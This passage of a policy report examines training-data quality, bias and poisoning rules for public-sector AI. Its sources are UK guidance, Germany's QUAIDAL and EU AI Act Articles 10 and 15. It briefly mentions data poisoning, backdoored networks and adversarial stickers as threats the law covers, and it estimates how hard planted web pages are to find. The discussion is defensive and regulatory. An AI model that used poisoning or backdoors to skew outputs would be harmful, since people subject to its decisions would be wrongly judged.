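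The guidance says it cannot prescribe a method for filtering false data out of web-scale collections, and calls the task "a best-effort endeavor". It advises buyers to consider demanding a certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data, but a supplier that had never looked for any could honestly sign one. The guidance also says that suppliers should ideally provide test results for their filters, which would be more useful because they would show how often the filters catch false data.

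The advice on input data mostly concerns drift. Operators should monitor a system's inputs and compare them with the training data. This would reveal a rise in rents, but not a fraudster who reported invented expenses of 190 instead of 260, because 190 is an ordinary amount.

### The UK checklist for government data

The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) are for departments that publish or share data. Their principles fall under four pillars: technical format, quality of data and metadata, organisation, and legal, security and ethical compliance. They include a checklist for teams to confirm, among other things, that they know where the data come from and how they are produced, that someone tracks format changes, and that known quality problems and biases are documented. Departments can score their answers on a four-point scale.

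The checklist covers only known biases, so it can miss those that nobody has looked for. If the claims office had never compared its files with the population, it would not know that any families were missing and could truthfully confirm that it had documented every known bias. The guidelines recommend tracking six measures of quality: accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, validity and uniqueness. Representativeness is not among them, but departments are supposed to describe it in notes for users, as the National Health Service does for some research data, including data behind models that analyse skin.

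The guidelines allow data sets to be incomplete as long as the data in them are correct. This is reasonable for blank fields, because a wrong amount usually does more harm than a missing one, but it is poor advice when whole kinds of case are missing. A system trained on records that include no large families can flag most of those families' honest claims, even if every record is correct.

The UK government advises against training systems on the summaries that departments often prepare for reports and dashboards, because combining records removes the detail and variation that a system needs to learn from. If the claims office passed on only the average claim in each district, an algorithm could not learn that large families claim more.

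The guidelines recommend protecting data by restricting access by role, encrypting files, logging access and changes, and tracing where the data came from. They describe tracing as a way to prevent accidental changes.

In 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published QUAIDAL, a voluntary catalogue that links quality criteria for training data to ways of measuring them. Developers can use it to prepare for the EU's AI Act, which makes data quality a legal requirement.

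### What "sufficiently representative" means

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include tools for sorting job applications and some systems that affect access to essential public services. If the claims office's system is one of them, Article 10 governs the data used to train and test it.

The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, all judged against the system's intended purpose. The Commission's summary above the article describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". That would be a much stricter rule, but the summary has no legal force.

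The requirement does not put a number on "sufficiently". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and must take account of the place and circumstances of its use. If large families make a fifth of genuine claims, a file with none of them would fail on almost any reading. A file in which they make up 5 percent is harder to judge. The office could argue that it had weighted those records to correct the average, and a critic could answer that five families are too few to represent all the others.

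The office has two ways to comply without rebuilding its file. Article 10 allows several data sets to meet the standard in combination, so the office could add a separate set of claims from large families. It could also narrow the system's purpose and send every large family's claim to a case worker. The training data would then no longer need to represent those families.

The phrase "to the best extent possible" makes the duty depend on what a developer could have done. An office with 200 claims can compare every amount with a receipt and would struggle to defend not doing so, but nobody can check a billion web pages this way. Two developers could therefore have the same share of false records and only one of them be in breach, so a buyer cannot infer from compliance how many errors the data contain. Recital 67, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, extends the same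 standard to labels (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

Article 10 also requires developers to address several matters that correspond to failures that have already happened, along with some others. They must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the developers of the US hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness would have had to write down that they were using costs as a measure of need. Developers must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's output influences its later inputs, as when recorded fraud determines where investigators look next. They must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and how to close them. They must also address the origin of the data, including the original purpose of collecting any personal data.

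The hardest case is still the office whose records are complete and accurate but document unfair decisions about newcomers. Only the search for bias could reveal the unfairness, and the office would need to know who the newcomers are.

A recent change in EU law makes part of the search for bias easier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI. This removes one legal excuse for not checking for bias, but an office still has to obtain the data and protect it.

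### The duty to counter poisoning

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers deliberate falsification, which Article 10 does not mention. It requires developers of high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components, and to inputs designed to make the model err. The article therefore applies to the clerk's invented claims, a supplier's backdoored network and a sticker on a stop sign meant to fool a model.

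Article 15 requires suitable measures, but no measure described so far is sure to succeed. What counts as suitable will depend largely on prEN 18282, a draft cybersecurity standard whose scope closely follows the article's wording. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution is adequate. The draft was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

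Article 15 is less clear about people entitled to supply data. Its general rule requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their results, and a clerk with a password is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The more specific passage on poisoning does not limit who the attacker can be, so it probably covers the clerk. A claimant who reports 190 instead of 260 is a harder case, because the model applies its cutoff correctly to the amount it receives. The remedy is to check the claimant's expenses, not to change the model.

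Article 26 adds a duty that covers unintentional errors in input data. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must ensure that the input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A form that counts rent twice would fall under this rule, but a claimant's lie might not, because the office does not control what claimants write.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Those for uses such as public services were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The table gives the current dates from the EU's Official Journal.

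| High-risk system | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as some public services or recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| System for public authorities already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Any other system already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in its design |

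An office that puts its system into use in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts in January 2028 has to comply at once. A significant change in design would end the older system's grace period early. It is debatable whether yearly retraining on new claims counts as such a change, because the design stays the same but the new records may produce a very different rule.

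The European Union gave the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one whose reference appears in the Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

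The standard that developers would most like to have for Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the draft prEN 18284. It is to define how to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*. Davenport (2025), writing as head of the responsible working group, reported in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the draft had sections on poisoned data and poisoned annotations (labels). He also pointed out that some of the legal wording was difficult to turn into a standard.

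### The documents compared

The table sets the European strategies beside the two sets of guidance and the EU law.

| Document | Incomplete coverage | Bias | Falsified training data | Falsified inputs | Provenance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's strategy, 2020 | Warns of selection bias | Remove during collection if possible | "Manipulation" in general | "Manipulation" in general | Metadata, traceability of bought services | Policy goals |
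| Austria's strategy, 2021 | Quality-assured data for developers | Unbiased design | Security standards to cover training data | "Manipulation" in general | Checks of how a system was created | Policy goals |
| Swiss federal strategy, 2025 | High-quality data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Traceability for generative models | Goals for federal offices |
| *AI Data Security*, 2025 | Representative data, unusual cases | Regular audits of training data | Hashes, signatures, filters | Monitoring of inputs | Signed log of changes | Voluntary |
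| UK guidelines, 2026 | Notes on representativeness | Notes on known biases | Access controls, change logs | Validation of incoming data | Item on the checklist | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | "Sufficiently representative" data | Search for bias and correct it | Measures "where appropriate" | Measures "where appropriate" | Origin and original purpose | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest |

The most detailed advice on falsified training data is voluntary, and the binding rule leaves the choice of measures to the developer. Practical advice is scarcest for falsified inputs.

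### What auditors and departments have found

Nobody can yet measure compliance with Articles 10 and 15, so the best evidence comes from audits against other standards. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using, some simple and some complex. Only three met all of its basic requirements. Nine cases are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but they show that agencies were using algorithms without basic safeguards several years after welfare offices began relying on algorithms.

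The Swedish audit of 2026 found that agencies rarely compared outcomes between ethnic groups. It was about discrimination in general, not learned systems, but an agency that has never made such a comparison is badly prepared to search its training data for bias.

In the UK, the National Audit Office has warned that departments invite misunderstanding and misuse when they release raw data without information on quality or origin. The UK government repeats this warning in its guidelines and concedes that many of its data sets lack adequate metadata. Its team interviewed seven public bodies and expert organisations about the obstacles:

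- The National Health Service has more than 50 systems for managing contacts and 190 for authorising access.
- The environment department, DEFRA, still runs over 500 services on paper forms.
- The Department for Work and Pensions described inconsistent data structures as a barrier to wider use of AI.
- The National Archives worried about digitising historical records without metadata.

These are departments' own accounts, and seven interviews are too few to show how common each problem is. They do suggest that many agencies would fail at an early step. A department whose records sit in 50 separate systems will struggle to work out who is missing from them, and a signed log helps little if someone typed up the record from a paper form years ago.

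Several interviewees also said that the people responsible for a data set often lack the authority to enforce standards or pay for repairs. In the claims office, the person who fills in the checklist may know that investigators open files only on large claims, but have no power to assign them to small ones.

An agency can also follow a procedure faithfully and learn little from it. The Swedish welfare agency's model was much more likely to select women than men, yet it would have passed the agency's equal-treatment test. An audit that checked only whether the agency had such a test would have found no problem.

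### Objections to the cost and the wording

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the Omnibus's changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time.

EU lawmakers accept part of the complaint. The Omnibus states that compliance has proved more burdensome than expected, and attributes this to late standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and assess systems. Lawmakers postponed the duties, extended some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and promised clearer guidance, all without lowering the level of protection. The articles on data quality and poisoning keep their substance, so Raposo regards the problem as frozen, while others may regard the protection as intact. Because of the postponement, people whom a new system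 wrongly selects for investigation cannot rely on these rules for at least 16 more months.

The burden of checking depends on the data. If the claims office checks about 300 random records and finds none false, it can be fairly sure, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1 percent are false. At half an hour each, that takes 150 hours, or about a month of one person's work, which is modest for a system that makes thousands of decisions a year. A developer who trains on a billion web pages, 250 of them planted, would need about a century of one person's work, at a minute a page, for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. The objection that checking takes too much work is therefore much stronger for large general models than for an agency's own files.

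The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer at present. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on high-risk systems, more than three months late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, explain that the draft covers only how to decide whether a system counts as high-risk, and that guidance on the duties will follow. The Act, as amended, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on data and on poisoning. Until those guidelines and the standards appear, developers have to guess how representative their data must be.

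A fixed number would be easier to apply but might make the data worse. If the law required 95 percent of records to be complete, the claims office could comply by deleting incomplete ones, which might remove the few large families in its data. A required share for every group would be harder to evade, but someone would have to choose the groups in advance, and the group underrepresented in the office's data might not be among them. A more workable rule would keep the wording "sufficiently representative" and require developers to publish the comparison behind their judgement, including the population they had in mind, the groups they compared and the source of the outside figures. The office would then have to report that large families make up 5 percent of those on file but 20 percent in reality, and a claimant, a court or an auditor could decide whether that was enough.
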